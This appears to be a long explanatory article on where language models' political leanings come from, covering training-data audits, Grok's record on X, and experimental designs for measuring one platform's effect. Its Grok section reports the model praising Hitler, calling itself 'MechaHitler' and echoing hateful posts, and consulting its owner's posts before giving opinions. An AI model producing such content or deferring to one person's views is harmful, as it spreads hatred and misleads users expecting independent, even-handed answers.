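A more serious problem for before-and-after experiments is that almost any training can change the scores. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models for four tasks, such as summarising and answering questions, using one political and one neutral dataset for each task. Four models, four tasks and two scores gave 32 comparisons for each kind of dataset. The neutral datasets changed the score significantly in 26 comparisons and the political datasets in 24.

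Further training can shift a model's political scores whatever the text's politics, so a shift after training on a platform's posts is weak evidence of inherited leaning without a comparison copy trained on neutral text. Feng and colleagues' main finding is better supported, because text from opposite sides generally moved the models in opposite directions, which a general effect of training can't explain. Kamal and colleagues counted how often scores changed, not whether they moved toward the politics of the text.

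### Essays instead of questionnaires

People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, but they often ask it to write something. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, built a test from such requests. They started with 1.77 million prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, and extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates such as "write a blog about". Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, so the full set contains

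212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts.

The language model Llama 3.1 70B then classifies each response as for the issue, against it or neutral. It sometimes confused "only in favour" with "mostly in favour", but it almost never labelled support as opposition. Because the test uses many templates, one odd wording has little effect on the result.

The researchers tested eight models from late 2024. When issues were worded neutrally, each model took one position in at least half of its responses on more than 70% of them. GPT-4o mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, consistently taking a side on 111 and staying neutral on 69. A consistent stance isn't always a fault, since 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism, but most of the others are contested.

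All eight models had very similar stances, although they came from four developers in the United States and China. Every model was closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on the 20 issues used for that comparison. The OLMo 2 family should have stood out if Reddit posts were the main reason for the leaning, because its developers had stopped using them as pretraining text.

Developers now run their own tests of political bias. In October 2025, OpenAI described one with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. The next month, Anthropic published one that makes the same kind of request from opposing sides and checks whether Claude answers both equally well. These tests are closer to how people use chatbots than questionnaires are, but they examine finished assistants that developers have trained to be even-handed. The scores therefore can't show whether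 the pretraining text was balanced, or which source or stage of training caused any bias they detect.

### Counting left and right in the training text

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined the training text itself in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026). They took large random samples from the data behind three open model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, leaving out code and mathematics. They then had two language models label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

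| Data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3, pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3, midtraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2, pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia, pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 instruction data | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

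About 95% of the documents are neutral, and left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset.

The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. In a set of news articles that people had labelled, it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. In a smaller set of documents from Dolma, it found 81% and 89%. If these were its only mistakes, the true ratio for Dolma 3 would be

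1.77 × (0.75 / 0.59) ≈ 2.25

using the news articles, or about 1.94 using the Dolma documents.

The classifier also gave political labels to neutral text, which may be a bigger problem because so much text is neutral. In the news set, it labelled 14% of the neutral articles left or right. The rate must be much lower for ordinary web pages, since only 6% of Dolma 3 received either label. But even at 2%, about a third of the documents counted as political would actually be neutral. If those mistakes fell equally on both sides, the true ratio would again be higher than 1.77, but it would be lower if the classifier tended to mistake neutral pages for left-wing ones, for example those about climate science.

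Ceron and colleagues checked the result by counting documents from well-known American news outlets. In Dolma 3, 85% of the political documents from these outlets came from left-leaning ones. But 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) count as left-leaning, so a corpus that drew equally on every outlet would have given nearly the same figure. The check therefore adds little evidence about the corpus. It also covers only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right.

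The instruction data has the highest ratio, but it contains few political documents and probably little platform conversation. One common topic in its political documents has keywords such as "assistant", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful", which sound like a chatbot declining an offensive request. A classifier that treats concern for minorities as left-leaning would count many such answers as left-leaning, so the high ratio may come partly from safety training.

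### What a correlation of 0.88 means

Ceron and colleagues also compared the stances in each dataset with those of the model trained on it. They used eight policy issues and gave each dataset a score for each issue:

score = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

A score of 1 means that every document with a stance supports the policy, and −1 means that they all oppose it. Their counts for RefinedWeb give these scores:

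| Policy | Support | Oppose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Larger welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (such as budget cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
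| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

The models were scored on their responses to 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. Each statement was put to a model in 72 different ways, 30 times each, which largely prevents a single odd wording from skewing the result. The scores for models and data had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect.

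That figure is high, but it is based on eight points per model. For Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, the correlation is also 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia and the Pile, it is 0.66, with an interval that includes zero, partly because Pythia gave many unusable answers. Five of the seven correlations in the average involve versions of Olmo 3, so they aren't independent.

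The choice of issues also makes a high correlation likely. The left usually supports the first four policies in the table and opposes the last four. A hypothetical model that took the left's side on all eight with equal strength would score 0.5 on the first four and −0.5 on the rest. Those scores aren't based on RefinedWeb, yet their correlation with the RefinedWeb scores is 0.91, slightly higher than Falcon 2's. A correlation of 0.88 therefore shows that the data and the models both lean left, but it is weak evidence that a model's strongest stances come from the issues on which its own data is most one-sided.

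It also can't show that a model got its stances from its own data. The scores for RefinedWeb and the Pile have a correlation of 0.997. When two correlations are known, the third has to lie within the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Falcon 2's stances correlate at 0.88 with those in its training data, RefinedWeb, whose stances correlate at 0.997 with those in the Pile. The correlation between Falcon 2 and the Pile must therefore be between about 0.84 and 0.91. Falcon 2's stances fit the Pile about as well as they fit its own data, even though its developers didn't train it on the Pile.

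Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish cause. The experiments with partisan text make a causal link plausible, but they used concentrated partisan text at the end of training, while political text of any kind makes up about 5% of a pretraining corpus. In post-training, language models write much of the instruction data that developers use, so a new model and its data may resemble each other because both resemble an older model.

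### One platform or the whole web

The leaning is hard to attribute to a single platform because the datasets are so similar. Ceron and colleagues chose model families whose training data overlaps as little as possible, yet the four pretraining datasets had almost the same pattern of stances, with an average correlation of 0.96. If Reddit were the main cause, datasets with more Reddit text should lean further left.

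Ceron and colleagues compared the sources behind seven model families, and only Falcon 2 has Reddit as a separate source. But they sampled Falcon 2's web pages, RefinedWeb, and not its Reddit posts, so those posts can't explain RefinedWeb's leftward tilt. Reddit's votes don't seem to explain it either. Olmo 3's developers chose web pages partly using upvoted answers, yet their dataset, Dolma 3, has a lower ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text than RefinedWeb or the Pile, which Ceron and colleagues describe as less curated. This is only suggestive, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

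A more likely explanation is that the English-language web contains more left-leaning political text than right-leaning text, at least by these classifiers' standards. News sites, campaign groups, universities and government agencies publish a lot about climate, health and equality. Models from different companies would then end up with similar stances even if no company had licensed Reddit data.

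This doesn't rule out a contribution from Reddit. Web crawls can include Reddit threads, and people on other sites quote and discuss them. The audit reports only one total for each dataset, so a single forum's contribution can't be separated out. A platform could also affect a model's stance on a few subjects that people discuss mainly there, such as moderation rules or video-game prices, without changing its average stance on eight broad policies.

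None of the seven model families in the comparison has X as a separate source, so their shared leaning is a poor guide to how a model would lean if its developer added a large volume of posts from X.

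## What Grok shows about training on X

Grok is the obvious model to check for an effect of X posts. Its developer, xAI, owns the platform, and Grok answers users there from an account of its own. (xAI now trades as SpaceXAI.) But X can affect one of Grok's answers by at least four routes:

- In pretraining, the base model learns to predict X posts along with other text.
- In post-training, the company can reward answers that resemble or rely on X posts, or train on users' conversations with Grok.
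- The system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before each conversation, can tell Grok how to treat posts and other sources.
- In live search, Grok looks up current posts while it answers.

Only pretraining and post-training change Grok's parameters. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, could have staff steer Grok through post-training or the system prompt without using any X posts, and the result might look just like the influence of X.

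### What the company has disclosed

xAI openly trains on X posts. In July 2024, X turned on a setting that let it use everyone's posts and conversations with Grok for training unless they opted out, without notifying them, as MacRumors' *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users* (2024) reported. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause from xAI's privacy policy under which X provides the public posts.

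The fullest official account is SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union that the company updated in August for Grok 4.6. It gives the amount of training text only as "more than 10 trillion tokens". It lists four examples of pretraining text: X posts, scientific text, legal and official documents, and source code. The company also used conversations with Grok and text generated by its earlier models. It says it excludes posts by X users who have opted out. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) refers only to "publicly available data", internal data and data to which the company has rights.

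Neither document gives X's share of the training data. Twitter used to report about 500 million tweets a day. At 30 tokens each, that is 15 billion tokens a day, so a week of tweets would make up 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus and a year of them about half. Many of those tweets were reposts, but the company has enough text for X's share to be anywhere from trivial to dominant.

xAI has gone to court to avoid saying more. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, and xAI sued to block it, as Simpson describes. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), xAI's complaint treats the number of tokens as a trade secret, along with any source more specific than "the Internet writ large".

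The order of training matters too. After pretraining Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI trained it further on engineering text and on model-generated material about reasoning and technical subjects, then post-trained it. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, tweets had large effects when models were trained on them near the end. Grok was trained on X posts much earlier, so the posts probably affect its style and reasoning less.

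### The episodes of July 2025

In June 2025, Musk complained that Grok was parroting the traditional news media and asked X users for "politically incorrect" but true statements to train it on. In early July, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports now instructed it to assume that some information from the media is biased. Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute.

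On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to hatred of white people. xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to the code around the model that had restored old instructions for 16 hours. These instructions told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Grok therefore tended to reinforce users' hateful posts.

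On this account, the system prompt caused the episode, and X posts contributed as part of the conversation the model was given, not as training text. The explanation is plausible because the worst replies came while the old instructions were active. Blevins and colleagues also found that models often echo the previous turn of a conversation, even without being instructed to.

That explanation is probably incomplete. Grok must have learned the antisemitic memes during training, whether from X, other forums or articles that condemn them. Post-training should also have made Grok refuse to repeat them whatever the tone of the thread, but it evidently hadn't done so reliably.

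Another problem appeared when xAI released Grok 4 on July 9. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer about which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. He guessed that Grok looked for Musk's views because it could identify itself as a product of xAI, which Musk owned. xAI later gave much the same explanation, saying that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for those of the company or Musk.

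Live search brought Musk's posts into the answer, but Grok most likely learned to look for them in training. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, xAI had trained Grok 4 to use certain tools, which it hadn't done with Grok 3. There's no sign that xAI meant to teach it to consult Musk. To fix the problem, the company told Grok in the system prompt to base its answers on its own analysis, not on Musk's stated beliefs.

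xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. A chatbot with live search can therefore repeat content from a platform within days, long before its developer trains another model on it.

### Grok's politics before the 2026 elections

Training on X posts does not appear to have made the Grok models of 2025 conservative. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports a study in which Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025, based on their perceptions of bias in the models' answers. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a test by the software company Promptfoo, also placed Grok 4 left of centre, though closer to neutral than most of its rivals, and found it harsher on Musk's companies than any other model was.

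The results are hard to reconcile with a strong rightward influence from X posts, but the posts could still have had some effect. An archive of X covers the years when Democrats dominated its political posts as well as the more Republican period since, and other web text may have outweighed the posts from both periods.

The Washington Post tested six models in June 2026, including Grok 4.3, by asking each one political questions and limiting answers to 30 words. A reporter judged whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the results for all six:

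| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 gave only one purely right-leaning answer, which was 3% of its total, so there were probably about 30 questions. Grok's 40% and 33% would then be 12 and 10 answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Grok gave far more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it's safer to call its record mixed than left-leaning.

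The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok resembles other chatbots because xAI trained it on the same data, or even on their outputs. This fits Ceron and colleagues' finding that different developers' pretraining data has nearly the same political pattern. It also fits the results for Arya, which the right-wing social platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles. Half of Arya's answers were purely left-leaning.

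On trans rights, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone at the company intervened on the topic. Training on X posts could also explain it, since Hickey and colleagues found that transphobic slurs rose sharply on the platform after Musk bought it. Deliberate tuning seems somewhat more likely, because X's conservative users also post about many other subjects on which Grok's answers leaned left. The company also advertises a political aim, as when a spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence".

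### Naming a candidate in 479 races

The clearest evidence of a Republican lean in Grok comes from a test before the midterm elections of November 2026. Convovo, a research and design studio that the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh leads, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The prompt named the race but not the candidates, and told the model to pick one person without hedging. Both models could search the web. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives counts from Convovo's published data, which contain three answers per race from each model:

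| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Declined | 375 | 313 |
| Other | 24 | 13 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The headline figures, 92% Republican for Grok and 97% Democratic for GPT, leave out the last two kinds of answer. Across all answers, Grok named a Republican 66% of the time and GPT named a Democrat 75% of the time, so each model still clearly favoured one party.

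Both models often picked the candidate who was less likely to win. In heavily Republican districts GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67, and in heavily Democratic ones Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Grok was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican faced a controversy such as sexual harassment claims.

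Live search led the two models to very different sources. Grok's results included X for 41% of its answers, a Christian conservative voter guide for 39%, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%. Grok also found nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content deals with the last three, so a licence for a platform's posts can affect live search as well as training.

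X posts can't explain most of Grok's Republican picks by themselves. If X appeared in 41% of the 1,437 answers, that is about 589 answers. Even if all of them named a Republican, the other 449 answers that chose between the parties would still include 952 − 589 = 363 Republicans, or 81%. So the lean must have been strong even when Grok's search results contained nothing from X.

### What happened without search

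At TechCrunch's request, Parikh turned off search, gave the models the candidates' names and repeated the test on 30 races. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 races, picked the Republican in one and declined in five. Grok declined in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. A later run covered all 479 races. 林 reports that Grok declined all three times in 441 of them, and GPT did so in 43.

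This result is more relevant than the 92% to the effects of training on X, because turning off search doesn't change the model's parameters or remove anything it learned from X posts in pretraining. Without search, GPT still preferred Democrats, which suggests that the preference came from its training, but Grok no longer preferred Republicans. If X posts had given Grok a strong and general preference for Republican candidates, it should still have named at least a few of them.

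A refusal doesn't prove a model is neutral. Grok may have a lean that its post-training stops it from expressing unless it has found something to cite, and three Democratic picks are too few to show which way that lean would go. The new prompt also changed two things at once, as 林 points out. The party labels might have made Grok more likely to decline, whether or not it could search.

Grok's lean could also come from how it searches. A model with search writes its own queries, and Grok searched more often for immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT searched more often for healthcare and abortion. Parikh suspects that both models were searching for reasons to support a lean they already had, but also says that the search pattern determines Grok's result. Both can be true if training affected which topics Grok looks up and which sites it relies on. Those habits could have come from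 X posts or from deliberate post-training.

The system prompt is another possibility. Convovo added no instructions of its own, but each request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens, or a page or two of text, that the researchers couldn't read or remove. Parikh called them potentially "hidden instructions". They could include directions about which sources to use, or nothing political.

OpenAI objects that Convovo tested a developer interface with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that this doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The objection is fair for ordinary use, since the ChatGPT and Grok apps both declined to answer the same question. But Parikh says that simple prompts later got the apps to make recommendations, and that these largely matched the earlier results. The developer interface is also better for tracing where a lean comes from, because a refusal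 in an app hides the preference researchers want to measure.

### Grokipedia's politicians

Musk has given more than $445 million to support Republicans in the 2026 midterms, according to Bot Mutiny, so readers may wonder whether Grok favours the candidates he backs. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, tested this on Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. They compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a classifier that estimates two probabilities for each sentence, that its author supports conservatives and that its author supports liberals. A biography's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability.

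In February 2026, 89% of the Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only 53% of the Democrats' did. The average shift was 0.126 for Republicans and almost zero for Democrats. Each party's average was nearly the same in November.

The politicians' own ideology accounts for much of this difference. For 1,022 members and former members of Congress, Koch and Posztos used a score based on roll-call votes, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. On average,

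shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

The biography of a Republican with a score of 0.5 shifts about 0.18 to the right, and that of a Democrat with a score of −0.5 shifts about 0.05 to the left. The shift is zero at a score of −0.3, so biographies of moderate Democrats move right and those of more liberal Democrats move left. These two movements roughly cancel out.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party. This describes the slope well, but there is also a modest tilt, since a politician exactly in the middle still shifts 0.067 to the right. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which both encyclopedias mostly framed subjects in left-leaning ways, though Grokipedia was somewhat further right.

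The biographies showed no clear sign of favouring Musk's candidates. Those of 27 Republicans whose races attracted at least $100,000 from his political action committee shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The confidence interval for the difference is −0.039 to 0.072, which rules out a large extra shift but not a small one. The test also provides little evidence about deliberate tuning in general, since someone who wanted a more conservative encyclopedia would not need to single out these 27 people.

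X posts could produce this stretching, because committed partisans write a large share of the political posts there. If so, we might expect more stretching for current politicians, whom X users argue about every day, than for people who left office long ago. But Grokipedia's lean rises with ideology 2.02 times as steeply as Wikipedia's among members of the current Congress, and 2.08 times as steeply in the whole group. So posts about particular politicians are probably not the main cause, though Grok could have learned a general habit of partisan writing from X.

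Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that person's supporters. The classifier may also be reacting to positions that Grokipedia merely describes. For example, it rated a conservative author as almost certain for Grokipedia's sentence about an abortion law signed by Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine. That sentence calls DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate", a description many of his opponents would accept. Koch and Posztos also don't know whether another company's model would write the biographies differently.

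## How to measure the effect of one platform

Researchers can measure the effect of one platform by training small models with and without its posts. Nobody outside the company can do this with Grok, so the tests of Grok can't show how much of its behaviour comes from X posts. Researchers first have to decide which quantity to measure, since "the effect of Reddit" could mean several.

### The quantity to measure

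The most useful one is the change in a model's behaviour when conversational text from one platform replaces the same amount from other platforms, while the topics, dates and lengths of the threads and all later training stay the same. If Y is a score for some behaviour, such as the percentage of hostile comments that the model agrees with, then

effect = average Y over runs with the platform's text − average Y over runs with the replacement text

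A run is the complete training of one model. The formula uses averages because two runs on the same text produce different models. Each run starts from different random parameters and usually processes the documents in a different order.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) distinguishes between removing a document, changing its weight and replacing one mixture with another, and warns that an estimate of the effect of one doesn't apply to the others. Deleting Reddit from a corpus also reduces the total amount of conversation in it. If a developer replaces Reddit instead, the measured effect depends on the replacement. Reddit threads might make a model ruder than Stack Exchange threads would, but more polite than 4chan threads would, so a result means little unless the developer names both sources.

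### Training small models from scratch

The most direct design is to pretrain small models on two mixtures that differ only in whether they include the platform's text. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *DataDecide*, where they trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text. They used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds for each combination of size and collection. One collection is Dolma, and another is Dolma without its Reddit posts.

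The ten multiple-choice benchmarks used to score the models don't measure manners or politics. But the models are public, so anyone could easily compare the writing style of the copies trained with and without Reddit. The comparison would be imperfect because the collection without Reddit doesn't replace the missing posts with other conversation. Dolma also stores each post separately, so neither copy was trained on many replies alongside the remarks they answer.

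Small models are only a rough guide to larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two data collections would produce the better model at 1 billion parameters. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some benchmarks were hard to predict at any size, including SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions. Nobody has shown that hostility or political leaning is easier to predict.

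### Continued pretraining and graded mixes

Continued pretraining costs far less and works on larger models, but it puts the platform's text at the end of training, where it probably has more influence. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) compared two closely matched corpora, made from 52,304 articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia. It trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each encyclopedia's versions, had each copy debate simulated users, and used language models to judge whether the copy accepted the users' arguments.

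The model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one after training on Wikipedia, and 1.2 points less likely after training on Grokipedia. The change was smaller in the larger Qwen3-32B, where the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. Since both encyclopedias covered the same subjects, the difference must come from how they treat them.

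Social platforms have no shared list of articles. The nearest equivalent is probably a set of threads from two sites, all linking to the same news story, which would match the threads by both topic and date.

A single comparison measures a platform's effect at only one share of the training data. Comparing several shares shows how the effect grows, but the platform's text has to replace other text so that the total stays the same. Li and colleagues added their 4chan posts to a fixed amount of clean text, so the model with the most 4chan text also trained on a third more tokens than the model with none. Xing and colleagues kept the total constant in their "Brain Rot" mixes. Their Llama model lost 14.9 points on science questions when popular short tweets replaced all of the control tweets. If the loss were proportional to the share, it would have been about 3 points at 20%, but it was 0.9.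 Training only on a platform's posts may therefore greatly overstate their effect when they make up 3% of a corpus.

### Separating a platform from its topics

A sample of Reddit may contain more talk about hobbies than a sample of X, and a model could become milder for that reason alone. Crossing two platforms with two topics separates these causes. Suppose researchers train models on each of four kinds of text and measure how often they contradict a user:

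| Training text | Football | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 10% | 30% |
| X | 14% | 34% |

In these invented figures, the platform makes a difference of 4 points and the topic a difference of 20. Suppose that an ordinary Reddit sample is three-quarters football, an ordinary X sample is three-quarters politics, and a mixed sample produces the average of its parts. The Reddit model would contradict users 15% of the time and the X model 29%. A researcher who compared only those two models would report a gap of 14 points, 10 of which come from the difference in topics.

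The four cells can also show whether the platform matters more for one topic than the other. If the X model contradicted users about politics 44% of the time, the platform gap would be 4 points for football and 14 for politics, and the average of 9 would be inaccurate for both topics.

Each topic needs more than one subreddit, because the results from a single one could reflect its moderators and regular members rather than Reddit as a whole. Drawing a different set of subreddits for each run would make the average more representative, and the spread between runs would include differences between communities.

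### Swapping the instruction data

Two assistants may differ because of their pretraining or because of what their developers did afterwards. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated these causes by swapping instruction data between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tuned each model separately on two sets of instructions with answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds per combination, which gave 12 models.

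The researchers tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement known from psychology. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking it a question that mentioned 74%. The model's score was the difference between the two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. The researchers then checked which models had similar lists of scores.

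| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 when members are no closer to their own group than to others. Models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, and models with the same instruction data were about 4% closer. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. That is fair as a comparison of the two sources, but even grouping by pretraining separates the models only weakly.

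The tuning method could have made this result more likely. To save money, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and may leave more of the original model intact. But versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully tuned on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT (a set of chatbot conversations) showed the same pattern.

The bigger limitation here is that OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in their text, so "pretraining" means all three together. Repeating the swap with two models that differ only in their conversational data would show whether a platform's effect survives different kinds of instruction tuning. The answer may depend on the behaviour being measured, since Reinhart and colleagues traced much of the assistants' writing style to tuning.

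### Tracing answers back to documents

Data attribution starts from a finished model's answer and estimates which training documents influenced it most. An exact calculation would require retraining the model without each document, so most methods use gradients. A document's gradient g is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to increase the loss on that document. Training moves them a small step the other way. If η is the size of the step, then

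change in the loss on the answer ≈ −η × (g of the document · g of the answer)

The dot in the brackets multiplies the two gradients number by number and adds up the results. When the gradients point in similar directions, the sum is positive, and training on the document lowers the loss and makes the answer more likely.

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion distinct documents used to train Olmo 3 7B and estimated each one's influence on four benchmarks. The scores for single documents were too noisy to use, so they averaged the scores within each of 576 categories. Each category combines one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, such as news article or question-and-answer forum.

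The three benchmarks on science and social-science questions drew on similar categories, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 between them, but SocialIQA's correlation with each was at most 0.22. The formats that most influenced SocialIQA were customer support, FAQ lists, and question-and-answer forums. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes SocialIQA's sources as mostly narrative and interpersonal writing.

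*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these documents mattered by using unlearning, which is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents while trying to preserve its other abilities. The researchers compared unlearning the most influential documents in a topic with unlearning random ones from the same topic. Unlearning the influential documents lowered the model's SocialIQA score by a median of 1.6 percentage points more. The extra loss was about 0.2 points on each of the two knowledge benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage. According to an abstract listed by MATS, a research training programme that supported the work, the method also identified documents whose unlearning damaged two other open models, though the influential categories differed.

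This is decent evidence that some conversational writing supports social reasoning, but it doesn't measure Reddit's effect, because the categories sort pages by topic and format, not by site. Grouping by site would be easy for documents with known URLs, but Matlin and colleagues caution that the scores of single documents don't add up to the effect of a group, and a platform's documents form a very large group. They also call unlearning an imperfect substitute for retraining, because the suppressed behaviour can return after training on unrelated facts.

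### The cost and error of attribution

The Olmo 3 study used about 37,000 hours on high-end AI processors (H200 GPUs). Its estimates also carry errors that vary with how the model was trained. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested another family of methods, which follow the steps of training. They left one example out of one training step, repeated the rest of the training and measured the change. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation between estimated and measured influence rankings was 0.16 to 0.33 with the usual formula, which assumes a simpler training algorithm than developers use. A corrected formula raised the correlation to 0.28 to 0.67, with the best results when the training steps were smallest.

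Results for other models are better. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which presents a software library for attribution, reports a correlation of 0.845 for the small model GPT-2. But researchers don't agree on which methods work best. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that plain keyword search does better than gradient methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

Scoring training documents by their influence on a model can also point to the wrong cause. Matlin and colleagues describe a study by Coalson and colleagues that used such scores to trace a small model's toxicity to its training documents. Deleting the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The scores had mixed up toxic passages with common function words and stray odd tokens. When the researchers suppressed only the toxic passages during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter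 and a tenth of its former level.

Rosser and Lee had even less success with broad habits in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a partly trained Olmo 3 on 25,000 example answers, used several attribution methods to find the examples most responsible for a behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. This worked no better than removing random examples for most behaviours they tried, including a liberal lean and presenting both sides. Refusing harmful requests was the main exception. The methods could find a narrow cause. In a separate test, one of them picked out nearly all the risky financial advice that had made a model misbehave, and removing it eliminated the misbehaviour.

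The liberal lean also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model only on coding problems. They suspect the lean was part of an assistant character the model had already learned, and that almost any chat training brings it out. Their experiment was small and did not change the earlier training. Still, if a platform's influence is spread thinly over millions of posts, attribution may not trace the influence to any particular post, and only replacing the posts as a group would reveal it.

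### A worked protocol

An experiment could measure Reddit's effect by comparing two arms of 1-billion-parameter models, with each model trained on 100 billion tokens. Both arms would share 97 billion tokens of web pages, books and code. The remaining 3 billion would be Reddit threads in one arm and threads from other forums in the second.

1. Collect whole threads from before November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and remove copies of them from the shared web pages.
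2. Sort the threads by topic, year and length, and take equal amounts from both sources in each group. If Reddit has 50 million tokens about home repair in 2019 and the other forums have 20 million, use 20 million from each.
3. Apply the same layout and the same filters to both sources. Don't match the threads on politeness or votes, which are part of what the experiment is meant to measure.
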